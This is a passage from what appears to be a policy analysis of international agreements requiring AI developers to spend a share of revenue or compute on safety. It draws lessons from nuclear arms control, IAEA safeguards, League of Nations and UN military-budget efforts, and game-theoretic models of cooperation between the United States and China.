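By December no negotiations had begun. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association points out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, have held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results.

China resists a three-way nuclear treaty with Russia and the United States and points to its smaller arsenal, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026). Russia and the United States each have more than 5,000 warheads, while China had about 600 in early 2025. An equal cap would either allow China a huge build-up or require enormous cuts from the other two. A percentage requirement for AI safety is easier to apply to unequal rivals, because a country with a tenth of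 the compute would have to do a tenth of the safety work.

None of these treaties limited what either country spent. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years, and New START would have allowed all of that spending as long as the missiles and warheads stayed within its limits.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

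The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a bargain between countries that had nuclear weapons and countries that didn't. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear powers. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from those five to negotiate towards disarmament. Almost every country has joined, although India, Pakistan and Israel never did and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

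The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, checks that members without nuclear weapons aren't diverting material to make them. Its system of checks, known as safeguards, works much like a warehouse audit. A plant reports its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the reports with their own measurements. The key figure is the material unaccounted for:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

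If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 100 kg, ships out 80 kg and ends with 519 kg, 1 kg is missing. That may be theft or measurement error. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so this accounting works well at a small plant, where measurement errors are well below that amount. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, roughly enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals to check that nobody has moved the material.

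Even perfect accounts don't include a plant that nobody declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme while the IAEA was checking the sites Iraq had declared. Governments responded in 1997 with a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access to more places at short notice. It is voluntary, and some countries have refused it.

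Compute could have similar accounts. The chips in a data centre can provide only so many hours a year, so inspectors could add up the reported hours and compare the total with that limit. But the accounts could balance without showing whether the reported safety work was genuine. Plutonium accounts don't have this problem, because the material is the same whatever its owner intends.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA checks the recognised nuclear powers least. They choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection and can keep their weapons programmes closed. An AI agreement modelled on the treaty would defeat its own purpose, because it would impose the strictest checks on countries with little frontier AI and the lightest on the United States and China.

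The IAEA is cheap by the standards of the AI industry. Its regular budget is more than €400 million a year, and over a third of that goes to safeguards. If AI developers had to spend 5% of revenue on safety, Anthropic alone would have owed $815 million for the first half of 2026. IAEA members pay compulsory shares based mainly on national income, with relief for poorer countries on the cost of safeguards. The United States pays about a quarter of the regular budget. Some members also make voluntary contributions.

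*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) compares the budgets of 20 international bodies and estimates that one enforcing AI standards would cost between $50 million and $500 million a year. The range is wide because little is known about what the body would do. Curl would base members' dues on how much they benefit, as the International Maritime Organization does by charging for the tonnage of each country's merchant fleet. For AI, the obvious equivalent is the amount of compute in each country.

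Curl also warns against relying on voluntary funding, since a body that checks both the United States and China will eventually upset one of them. One alternative is to charge companies for audits. Charging 45 companies about $200,000 each would raise roughly $9 million a year. That price looks low, because METR used about $400,000 worth of model access alone to investigate one hack.

### The League's attempt to cap defence spending

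In February 1932 about sixty countries met in Geneva for the disarmament conference of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. A draft treaty proposed a cap on each country's total defence spending, with separate caps on spending for army and naval weapons. The conference asked a committee of budget experts whether such caps were possible.

The League of Nations' *Report of the Technical Committee* (1933) gives the experts' conclusions after thirteen months of work. They examined the accounts of 19 countries in full and those of another ten in part. Together these 29 countries made up about 90% of world military spending. The other 31 countries at the conference had sent incomplete papers or none.

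The experts first defined defence spending as the peacetime cost of creating, maintaining and training armed forces and of immediate preparations for mobilisation, plus a list of other items, including subsidies to arms makers. They left out spending that mainly served civilian purposes, even if it would help in a war. The German member, from his country's finance ministry, objected that some large costs were so close to the line between military and civilian spending that governments would have to decide for themselves whether to report them. The same problem would arise with AI safety work that also improves a product.

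Each country would copy its figures into a common form, called the Model Statement. It would attach tables showing where each figure came from in its published accounts, so that an outsider could trace it. This is a good idea for AI as well. A developer that reported $2 billion of safety spending could attach a table linking it to the salaries and chip costs in its audited accounts. The auditor would still have to decide what counted as safety spending, but the company couldn't quietly give investors one set of figures and regulators another.

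The experts also had to decide when spending happens. They rejected the budgets that parliaments vote, because those are only estimates, and chose actual payments. A government could then evade the cap by taking delivery of weapons and paying later, so they proposed a second condition:

payments this year + value of arms received but not yet paid for ≤ the year's limit

If the limit were 100 million francs, a country that paid 100 million and received weapons worth another 30 million on credit would exceed it by 30 million.

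This danger was real. From 1934 Germany paid arms makers partly with bills issued through a shell company called Mefo, which by 1938 had kept about 12 billion Reichsmarks of borrowing out of the published accounts. A cap on payments alone would have missed this borrowing for years. The experts' extra condition would have applied to the purchases, but it would have caught them only if Germany had reported the deliveries.

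### Why spending was a poor measure of arms

The League's experts concluded that "armament expenditure is not a criterion for comparing armaments." Pay differed most between countries, since one might have cheap conscripts and another well-paid volunteers. Costs also varied within a country. Two British torpedo boats from a naval dockyard cost about £226 per ton, while two from the private builder Vickers cost about £200.

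Military spending and strength could even move in opposite directions. A country that finished building a fortress one year and installed its guns the next would spend less in the second year but be stronger. Another country might use up its stocks for several years and then spend heavily to replace only part of them, so its budget would rise while its stocks remained smaller than before.

The experts found that comparing one country's figures over time was much more useful, as long as the country kept the same accounting rules and the figures were corrected for changes in pay and prices. An AI agreement could also rely on comparisons over time. Even if the United States and China never agreed that their safety budgets were comparable, each could see whether the other's leading developers had cut their safety work since the previous year.

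A commission of government delegates discussed the experts' work in May 1933. The League of Nations' *Report of the National Defence Expenditure Commission to the General Commission* (1933) records that 18 delegations thought the first treaty could include a cap on total spending. Germany, Italy, Austria, Hungary, Bulgaria and Cuba wanted four or five years of compulsory published accounts before deciding whether caps would work. Japan accepted the principle but said the conditions weren't ready. The United States leaned towards publishing first, and Britain reserved its opinion.

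Some objections were about the changing value of money. Many currencies had lost their link to gold, the dollar most recently, so nobody knew what a fixed sum would buy in a few years. If prices fell by a fifth, a fixed cap would pay for 25% more weapons. Supporters replied that a permanent commission could adjust the limits and that only a currency collapse like Germany's in 1923 would make that unworkable.

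Differences in accounting caused as much difficulty. Some governments were up to nineteen years behind with their accounts. Even prompt countries would need fourteen months after the end of a financial year to produce the common form. France and Belgium promised to meet that deadline, and supporters argued that other countries could promise the same. Japan insisted that auditors be independent of the governments they checked.

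These were real difficulties, but the vote also followed political lines. France and several of its allies were in favour, while four of the six countries that wanted to wait had lost the First World War and resented the limits already imposed on them. All the delegations agreed that countries could publish their total spending immediately, so accounting problems alone can't explain why nothing followed.

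Germany left the conference and the League of Nations in October 1933. By the summer of 1934 the experts had drafted a separate convention on publishing defence spending, which appears in a League list of conference papers. Governments never adopted the convention, and the conference faded away as Europe rearmed.

A required share avoids one of the League's problems because changes in prices or exchange rates affect both safety spending and the total, leaving the percentage the same. But if research salaries rise faster than chip prices, the share of its money that a developer spends on safety can rise while the share of its compute used for safety stays the same. Governments would therefore have to choose a measure, such as money or compute, before they chose the percentage.

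### The 10% cut and the reporting form

The Soviet Union revived the idea at the United Nations in 1973. It proposed that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their military budgets by 10% and give part of the savings to developing countries. The General Assembly passed a resolution calling for this, but the other four permanent members opposed it, according to *Reduction of military budgets* (1988) by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

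The assembly also set up a committee to distribute the savings. The committee never met because the nuclear powers disagreed (United Nations, *Reduction of Military Budgets*, 1980).

Britain's explanation, which a minister gave to UK Parliament (1977), was that the resolution ignored differences in how countries calculated their military budgets and the lack of adequate information on some of those budgets. This objection was correct, though it also suited a government that didn't want to cut its budget. The Soviet Union published a single defence figure each year, which Western governments considered far too low. In 1989 its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, put the true total at 77.3 billion roubles, compared with a published figure of 20.2 billion.

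On those figures, a 10% cut in the published budget would have been 2 billion roubles, or 2.6% of the real one. The Soviet Union could have made that cut by moving 2 billion roubles of costs to another ministry, without giving up any tanks. A country that published its whole budget, as the United States largely did, would have had to make the full cut. A government could hide a state AI laboratory's costs in the same way.

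A second problem was that even spies with good information could misjudge prices. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet military spending as a share of the economy because it had learned that Soviet weapons cost more to make than it had thought, not because it had found a larger military.

A companion resolution to the call for a cut passed by 93 votes to 2, with 26 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Reduction of the military budgets of the States permanent members*, 1973). It led to a study by experts, who concluded that governments had to agree on what counted as military spending before they could negotiate cuts. Later groups designed a standard form, a large grid with types of cost down the side and parts of the armed forces along the top.

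Fourteen countries, including the United States and France but not the Soviet Union or China, tested the form in 1979 and 1980. The experts found it practical but were much less confident about comparing the results, as their examples of military budgets in dollars show.

| Country | At exchange rates | Adjusted for what money buys |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany | $19.4 billion | $14.2 billion |
| Netherlands | $4.5 billion | $3.2 billion |
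| Italy | $7.0 billion | $7.3 billion |

Changing the method lowered the figure for West Germany's budget by 27% and raised Italy's by 5%. Both methods were defensible, and the adjusted one used economy-wide prices because nobody had suitable prices for weapons. The experts wrote that verification had so far received little attention beyond a brief introduction in 1974. Seven years after the Soviet proposal, the UN had a form for reporting military budgets but no way to check the reported figures.

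The General Assembly adopted the form on 12 December 1980, according to the U.S. Department of State's *United Nations Instrument for Reporting Military Expenditures* (2002). The form still exists, in several simpler versions. UNODA's *Military Expenditure* explains that its purpose gradually shifted from helping governments cut spending to promoting openness and trust. Reporting is voluntary, and the assembly renewed its annual request in December 2025, as UNODA's *Note Verbale MILEX Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026) records.

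Most governments ignore the request. By July 2025, 62 had sent reports for the latest year, according to the United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025). Only 23 used the full form. Another eight, including Andorra and Liechtenstein, reported no military spending. France was the only permanent member of the Security Council among the 62. Participation was also low in 2014, when SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, counted 49 reports by September.

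Secrecy doesn't seem to be the main reason for this, since many governments that don't report still give their military budgets to SIPRI or international lenders, according to a United Nations assessment. The assessment suggests that they doubt the form's usefulness, find many of its categories irrelevant or lack the staff to complete it. The United States and Britain publish long defence budgets at home but weren't on the 2025 list. If reporting on AI safety were equally voluntary, and nothing depended on it, governments would probably lose interest in the same way.

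### Nuclear safety without a number

Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers civilian nuclear power plants, in 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl accident. Its members include the United States, China and Russia. Article 11 requires each member to ensure that "adequate financial resources" are available for the safety of every plant throughout its life. The convention also requires enough qualified staff and a regulator with the money and authority to do its job.

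The convention sets no percentage. New reactors, old reactors and reactors awaiting demolition need very different sums, so a fixed share would be too high for some and too low for others. The word "adequate" also leaves less room for relabelling, because an operator can't comply just by reclassifying other costs as safety spending. But a breach is hard to prove, because a government can call almost any budget adequate until something goes wrong.

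Members check one another through peer review. Every three years, each government writes a report on its nuclear plants and their regulator, other governments send questions, and they discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. Governments are not fined for poor reports, and no inspectors check whether the reports are true.

Japan had belonged to the Convention on Nuclear Safety from the start, yet its nuclear regulator was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power when the Fukushima plant failed in 2011. Years of reports and questions under the convention's peer review hadn't fixed that. Switzerland later proposed adding a requirement on plant design to the convention, but members rejected it in 2015 and issued a non-binding declaration instead. Peer review may still help regulators learn from one another when their governments already want safe plants, but it puts little pressure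 on a government that doesn't.

An AI agreement could combine the two approaches. Governments could promise that developers will devote adequate resources to safety, along with at least a set percentage of their compute. Meeting the percentage then wouldn't excuse a developer whose safety work was plainly insufficient. Enforcing the general promise would depend on criticism, since only the percentage would give other governments something specific to check.

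### When inspection gives too much away

Checking what percentage of revenue AI developers spend on safety would mean letting a rival government look inside those companies. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the need for this kind of access is the main obstacle to arms control. Two rivals would often be better off if both bought fewer weapons. But each needs to see enough to know the other isn't cheating, and the same information can help it win a war. An inspector who learns how many missiles a country has may also learn where they are and how well it defends them.

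An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of inspection is high enough to prove compliance and low enough to be safe. Sometimes no such level exists. Coe and Vaynman find this in the great-power arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq's dispute with UN inspectors after 1991. They estimate that these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

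Iraq had some reason to worry about the inspectors. Press reports in 1999 revealed that American intelligence had used the inspections to listen in on Saddam Hussein's security services. This worry helps explain why Iraq kept obstructing inspectors even after it had destroyed most of its banned weapons, though it doesn't excuse Iraq's conduct, since Iraq was also hiding things it had promised to disclose.

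The argument also helps to explain why SALT began by limiting missile silos. Satellites could count silos without revealing much that would help in an attack, and inspectors could later count warheads under a cover that hid their design. Cuts to military budgets were harder to verify. To prove that a 10% cut was real, the Soviet Union would have had to open the accounts of its weapons laboratories and arms factories, and nobody found a way to check that spending without exposing military secrets.

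The same conflict is more severe for AI laboratories. A country whose spies learn how a warhead works still needs plutonium and a factory, which take years to obtain. If a Chinese inspector at an American developer learned a better way to train models, Chinese developers could start using it within weeks on the chips they already had. China would face the same risk if American inspectors visited DeepSeek.

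| What inspectors see | What it proves | What it could give a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and power use | Total compute | A rough idea of capacity |
| Whether chips are training or running models | The size of training runs | The timing of new models |
| Summaries of safety projects | That the work is plausible | Research priorities |
| Code, data and results | Whether the work really concerns safety | Training methods and model designs |

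To be confident that a developer was meeting its safety share, a foreign government would need at least some of the information in the last row. A minimum for safety requires less inspection than a cap on capability research. Inspectors checking a cap need some view of every job to rule out undeclared capability work. With a 25% minimum, they need to know the total compute but examine only the quarter that the developer claims as safety work, so the developer can keep the details of the rest confidential.

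The developer would also choose what to put in that quarter, so it could keep its most valuable secrets out. But the best safety research often studies the newest model, so foreign inspection, like compulsory publication, could push safety research towards older models.

Security spending is even harder for other governments to verify, because a developer that explained its defences to a rival government would weaken them. An international spending minimum should probably exclude it and let each country's own auditors check it.

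Software that read a developer's code and reported only possible violations could do part of the job of the cover used in nuclear inspections. Both governments would need to trust the software, but each would suspect the other of having altered it. They would also have to agree on a definition of safety spending detailed enough for a program to apply, which counting warheads never required.

### AI agreements that count chips

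Most proposals for an AI treaty avoid the problem by limiting chips and computation, much as the nuclear treaties limited launchers and warheads. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would set standards for frontier AI and check that countries followed them, as the IAEA does for nuclear material. Under a linked Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. Each of these chips would have an identity number and be listed in a register, and auditors would check a random sample.

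Belfield argues that the makers of advanced chips are easier to monitor than the makers of nuclear equipment. Each sensitive item on the nuclear export list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. The largest training runs also need huge, expensive data centres. Belfield concedes that this argument would be much weaker if developers could train strong models with fewer chips or spread the work over many small sites.

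Scher, Abecassis and colleagues go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligent AI built with present methods would lead to human extinction. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence.

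The plan would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the upper limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden chips through sales records, power use and whistleblowers, and inspectors would have continuous access to declared chips.

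Scher and colleagues admit that under the plan the United States would lose its lead in AI and sensitive information could leak. They think both are acceptable compared with a race to build superintelligence. A government that puts the risk of extinction at 1% instead of 50% may well disagree, so the plan requires far more agreement about the danger than a rule that developers spend a modest share of revenue on safety.

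A limit on training calculations also faces the problem that weakened SALT. The superpowers fixed the number of launchers and then put more warheads on each missile. Developers could similarly look for ways to train stronger models with the same number of calculations. Scher and colleagues expect this, so they would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines the checks.

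To enforce that ban, inspectors would have to judge what research is for, which counting chips was meant to avoid. Many algorithmic advances need only a handful of chips, and the plan allows up to 16 outside monitored sites. Inspectors would therefore have to find small research projects, and they would have even less physical evidence of each project's purpose than they would for a developer's declared safety work.

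A register of chips would still help an agreement on safety spending. It would give both governments a shared estimate of each developer's total compute, which a developer or state laboratory would otherwise have a reason to understate. Under a 25% rule, a developer with a million registered chips would have to devote the equivalent of 250,000 chips' running time to safety work. Another government could calculate that figure from the register, but it would have to send inspectors to find out what the chips were used for.

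## Why governments would join or stay out

Even if the United States and China could check each other's safety spending, each would still have to decide that an agreement was worth joining. No court can make either of them comply, so an agreement would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each government prefers to join and stick to it, given what the other does.

### Free riding and racing

Suppose two countries can each spend one unit of money on safety. Because safety methods spread and accidents cross borders, each unit spent is worth 0.6 units to each country.

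| | B pays | B doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays** | 0.2 each | A loses 0.4, B gains 0.6 |
| **A doesn't pay** | A gains 0.6, B loses 0.4 | 0 each |

If B doesn't pay, A loses 0.4 by paying. If B pays, A gains 0.6 by not paying and only 0.2 by paying. A is better off not paying in either case, and the same is true for B, so neither pays, although each would gain 0.2 if both did.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, expect this kind of free riding among both companies and governments. They also describe an exception, the "privileged group", whose members gain so much from their own spending that they pay regardless of what others do. If a unit were worth 1.1 to A instead of 0.6, A would pay for it alone and still gain 0.1.

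Suppose the countries are in a race and the safety money comes out of capability research. A country that pays alone then also falls behind its rival, which lowers its own payoff by 0.5 and raises its rival's by the same amount.

| Outcome | Without a race | With a race |
|---|---|---|
| Both pay | 0.2 each | 0.2 each |
| Neither pays | 0 each | 0 each |
| One pays: the payer | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| One pays: the other country | 0.6 | 1.1 |

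An agreement is worth as much as before, but a country now gains more by cheating and does more harm to the country that keeps its word. A country that gains 1.1 from its own spending is no longer an exception, because it would still lose 0.4 overall by paying alone.

Repeated dealings can deter cheating. Suppose the countries decide each year whether to pay, and both permanently stop paying once either cheats. Without a race, a country that cheats gains 0.6 once and loses 0.2 a year, so cheating is worthwhile unless the agreement would otherwise last at least about three years. With a race, the threshold is five and a half years. If the cheating goes unnoticed for two years, both thresholds roughly double. The takeoff period in Gan's model lasts only 18 months, so the threat of ending cooperation may not deter much cheating.

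The leader may have another reason to refuse, because the follower could close part of the gap while both countries slow down, even if neither cheats. If that part of the gap were worth 0.3, the leader would end up at −0.1 and the follower at 0.5. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the American lead over China at around seven months, so an American president would probably ask how much of that lead an agreement would erase.

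Some safety work fits neither version. If a loss of control anywhere harms everyone, care in one country achieves little while the other is reckless. Suppose paying costs each country 1, and each receives a benefit of 1.2 if both pay and nothing if only one does. A country that expects its rival to pay then does better by paying too, since it gains 0.2 after costs instead of nothing. The difficulty is trusting the rival to pay. Running powerful models carefully looks more like this case, while publishing safety methods looks more like the free-riding case, because anyone can use them.

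### Barrett's theory of self-enforcing agreements

The economist Scott Barrett's paper *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) and book *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) work out how much self-enforcing international agreements can achieve. In his analysis, an agreement is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Any threat used to keep members in must be one the remaining members would want to carry out.

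The result is discouraging when many countries are involved. With ten countries, the original numbers and no race, two countries can form a stable agreement and gain 0.2 each. If one left, the other would stop paying, because the 0.6 benefit from paying alone wouldn't cover its cost of 1. A third country would gain 0.8 by joining, but it gains 1.2 by staying out and benefiting from the two members' spending, so the agreement stays at two members. The ten countries gain 10 in total, compared with 50 if all of them paid.

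If a unit is worth only 0.15 to each country, seven countries must join before contributing makes sense. A seven-member agreement captures 70% of the possible gains, which total only 5. Barrett concluded that large agreements tend to hold only when the gains from cooperation are small.

This is less discouraging for AI than for the climate, because an agreement between just the United States and China would cover most of the leading AI developers, while a two-country agreement would do little to reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Free riding by countries without frontier developers would do little harm until some of those countries had frontier developers of their own.

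Barrett's remedy is to write terms that change what each country gains by joining, as the Montreal Protocol did with trade restrictions and payments. One inexpensive term is a minimum membership requirement. An AI treaty could take effect only after both the United States and China had ratified it, so neither would risk paying alone at the start, though either could still cheat later.

According to Finke, great powers that couldn't shut down each other's data centres would stay in an agreement mainly to protect their reputations, which matter only as long as countries expect to keep gaining from trade with one another. Finke would also let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, because governments are more willing to join an agreement they can leave. Finke suggests a notice period of four months, about as long as the fastest data-centre project so far took to build.

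Uncertainty about the danger makes agreement harder. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg had groups of players contribute money to avoid a shared loss. Most groups raised enough when players knew the amount needed, but when players knew only a range, groups gave too little and almost always suffered the loss. No government knows whether 5%, 25% or any other share of compute would prevent an AI catastrophe, so each can tell itself that a bit less would be enough.

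### One number for everyone

Negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol had to settle a separate emissions limit for each country, and every government wanted a loose limit for itself and strict ones for the rest. In *Can Negotiating a Uniform Carbon Price Help to Internalize the Global Warming Externality?* (2014), the economist Martin Weitzman argued for negotiating a single carbon price. A government that votes for a higher price raises its own costs, but it also makes every other country cut more. The benefit it gets from those cuts offsets its wish to keep its own costs low. Each government keeps the money it collects, so governments don't have to agree on how to divide it.

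David MacKay, Peter Cramton and two co-authors illustrated a similar argument with a game in *Price carbon — I will if you will* (2015). Ten players have $10 each. The organiser doubles every dollar they put in a pot and shares the total equally. A dollar returns only 20 cents to the player who gives it, so selfish players give nothing. Now suppose everyone must give the lowest amount that any player proposes. Raising that amount by $1 costs each player $1 and returns $2, so even selfish players propose the full $10.

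A spending share has some of the same appeal, since there is one rate and the money stays at home. In the two-country example, each government chooses between 0.2 and nothing under a binding common rate. But in the game an organiser makes everyone pay, and governments have no such organiser.

The argument also holds only if the number costs each side a comparable amount, and a share of revenue would cost them very different amounts. In the invented figures below, American developers earn most of the revenue, so they would pay most of the total.

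| | American developers | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | $100 billion | $8 billion |
| Research budget | $80 billion | $20 billion |
| 5% of revenue | $5 billion | $400 million |
| That sum as a share of research budget | 6.25% | 2% |
| 5% of research budget | $4 billion | $1 billion |

If China proposed a rate of 20% of revenue, its own developers would owe $1.6 billion and American developers would owe $20 billion. A high rate would cost China little and burden its rival, so the restraint Weitzman relied on would be gone. The United States would have an equally selfish reason to want a low rate.

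Cheap models widen the gap. When China's DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million output tokens (fragments of words), while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable o1 model. At 5% of revenue, OpenAI would have had to spend $3 on safety for every million tokens, and DeepSeek about 11 cents. DeepSeek also let anyone download R1 and run it without paying DeepSeek, and that use added nothing to the revenue on which its safety spending would be calculated.

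Compute is a better candidate for the common number, because a 25% share takes the same fraction of each side's chips whatever its developers charge. But China could object that American export controls keep its stock of chips small, and that equal percentages would preserve the American advantage. The two governments would also have to agree on how to convert hours on Chinese chips into hours on American ones. Even a compute share would therefore take several negotiations, because they would have to settle the base, the conversion and the list of qualifying work before the rate.

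### Gan's model of two rivals

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long two rival countries would keep an agreement to pause frontier AI. The agreement stops all capability research for up to 36 months, while safety research continues. This is much more drastic than a spending floor, but one version also requires both countries to do the same amount of safety research, which is close to a matched floor.

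The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader. So if the leader stops and the follower secretly continues, the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. The countries value the possible outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | Value to a country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
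| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.6 |

These values come from a few simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country and full control over the future is worth 4, with control split equally if both pause or both develop AI. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff and developing AI subtracts 0.8. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

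A country caught cheating in time ends up in a race worth 1.0. If the chance of being caught is about 32%, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as complying. Inspectors therefore don't need to be nearly certain of catching a cheat, but they do need to catch it before it catches up. If w is the number of months they have and m is the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce, deterrence requires

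m ≥ 0.383 ÷ w

Monitoring costs each country 27 × m. At the start, w is 12, so monitoring costs 0.86, well below the 1.5 that each country gains by pausing instead of racing.

Compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner. It would take 8.6 months to catch up if it started after one year of pausing, and 5.7 months if it started after two. At two years, adequate monitoring would cost 1.8, more than the agreement is worth. The agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

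| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |

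Matched safety research makes the pause safer. Gan's simulations suggest that it cuts the risk of a full 36-month pause by about a third, so the chance of catastrophe in the example falls from 10% to 6.8%, and a mutual pause is then worth 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, each country is willing to pay more for monitoring, and a window of 5.4 months is enough. The extra months disappear if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

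If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation doesn't break down in month 31.8. Only 4.2 months of the 36-month pause remain by then, so the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating rival could catch up, and the game no longer applies.

The exact months are not very reliable, because Gan writes that there is no evidence for choosing the values placed on survival and control. If a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe, as in the simulations, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, the leader would rather wait than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to respond isn't believable. In a milder version, where full-speed development carries a 25% risk, cooperation ends almost at once.

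Some other assumptions favour the agreement. Monitoring costs only money in the model, so inspectors never learn secrets that a rival could use. Deterrence also relies on a 32% chance of being caught, which means a country that cheated would get away with it 68% of the time. Even when cooperation can hold, mutual racing is also a stable outcome, so the countries could end up racing because they don't trust each other. Another assumption works against the agreement. Gan counts a temporary lead as decisive, although in the simulations a leader that restarted on schedule would still finish first. The general point that growing compute leaves less and less time to respond depends much less on these assumptions.

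### What a floor in one country could do

Gan also simulates a spending floor without any agreement. Only the leader devotes 25% of its compute to safety. It diverts the extra compute from serving customers and keeps its capability research at full speed, while the follower races. In the simulation, the chance of a catastrophe anywhere falls from 80% to 57%.

The leader keeps its lead this way, so the race objection mostly no longer applies, though the usual free-riding problem remains. This is a good argument for a spending floor in the United States even if China refuses one. But Gan's model leaves out customers. If they moved to cheap Chinese models, American developers would have less money for chips and could fall behind later.

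The benefit also depends on whether the follower remains dangerous after the leader finishes. The 57% figure applies if the danger ends, perhaps because the leader uses its AI for defence. If the follower carries on to the same level, the risk is 99% with or without the leader's floor.

In that harsher case, the follower's safety work matters a lot. Gan tests a leader that puts 25% of its compute into safety and only 7.7% into capability research.

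| The follower's safety work | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Learns at half the leader's normal rate | 90% |
| Learns at the leader's normal rate | 51% |
| Learns at half that rate, but adopts half of the leader's safety progress | 35% |

Sharing safety methods with a rival could therefore help more than getting that rival to spend more on safety. This strengthens the case for requiring developers to publish their safety work, with or without a treaty.

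### Where governments and companies stand

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists several reasons researchers give for preferring international rules to national ones: the chip supply chain and the harm from AI both cross borders, and countries that compete without an agreement may neglect safety. The American government draws nearly the opposite conclusion from this competition.

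President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He said the United States opposed "anything to control and stifle SI" (super intelligence, his preferred name for AI), according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Under his June executive order, the government asks for up to 30 days of access to new frontier models before release, but developers may decline, and the order rejects compulsory licensing, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026). A compulsory spending share would be a sharp change from this voluntary approach, though Congress might want one more than the White House does.

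China's government talks about restraint more readily, though in general terms. Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). At the same summit, Xi called AI one of the "engines of innovation-driven growth" and urged wider use of it (IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026)). China wants both safety work and fast growth, and a modest spending floor, unlike a long pause, would allow both.

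Chinese scholars who favour cooperation also keep their proposals modest. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. Another scholar, quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina, calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and prefers exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and ways to communicate about incidents. A spending share would go well beyond these proposals if it required each country to admit the other's inspectors to its laboratories.

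The European Union has gone furthest in regulating its market, and its AI Act already binds foreign developers that sell there. It has few frontier developers of its own, so a required spending share would cost its companies little and make the AI it imports safer. The EU would therefore probably support the requirement, but its developers would add little to total safety spending. The EU and China signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, while the United States and Britain declined to sign.

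AI companies and investors disagree about regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to include pacing. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Senate in May 2025 that requiring government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous". The investor Marc Andreessen argued against restraint in a 2023 essay that named Chinese "global AI dominance" as AI's greatest risk. Someone who believes that will think even a small minimum for safety spending gives China an advantage, unless China has one too. Leading companies could still accept a minimum if it bound all their rivals.

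### Talks at the United Nations

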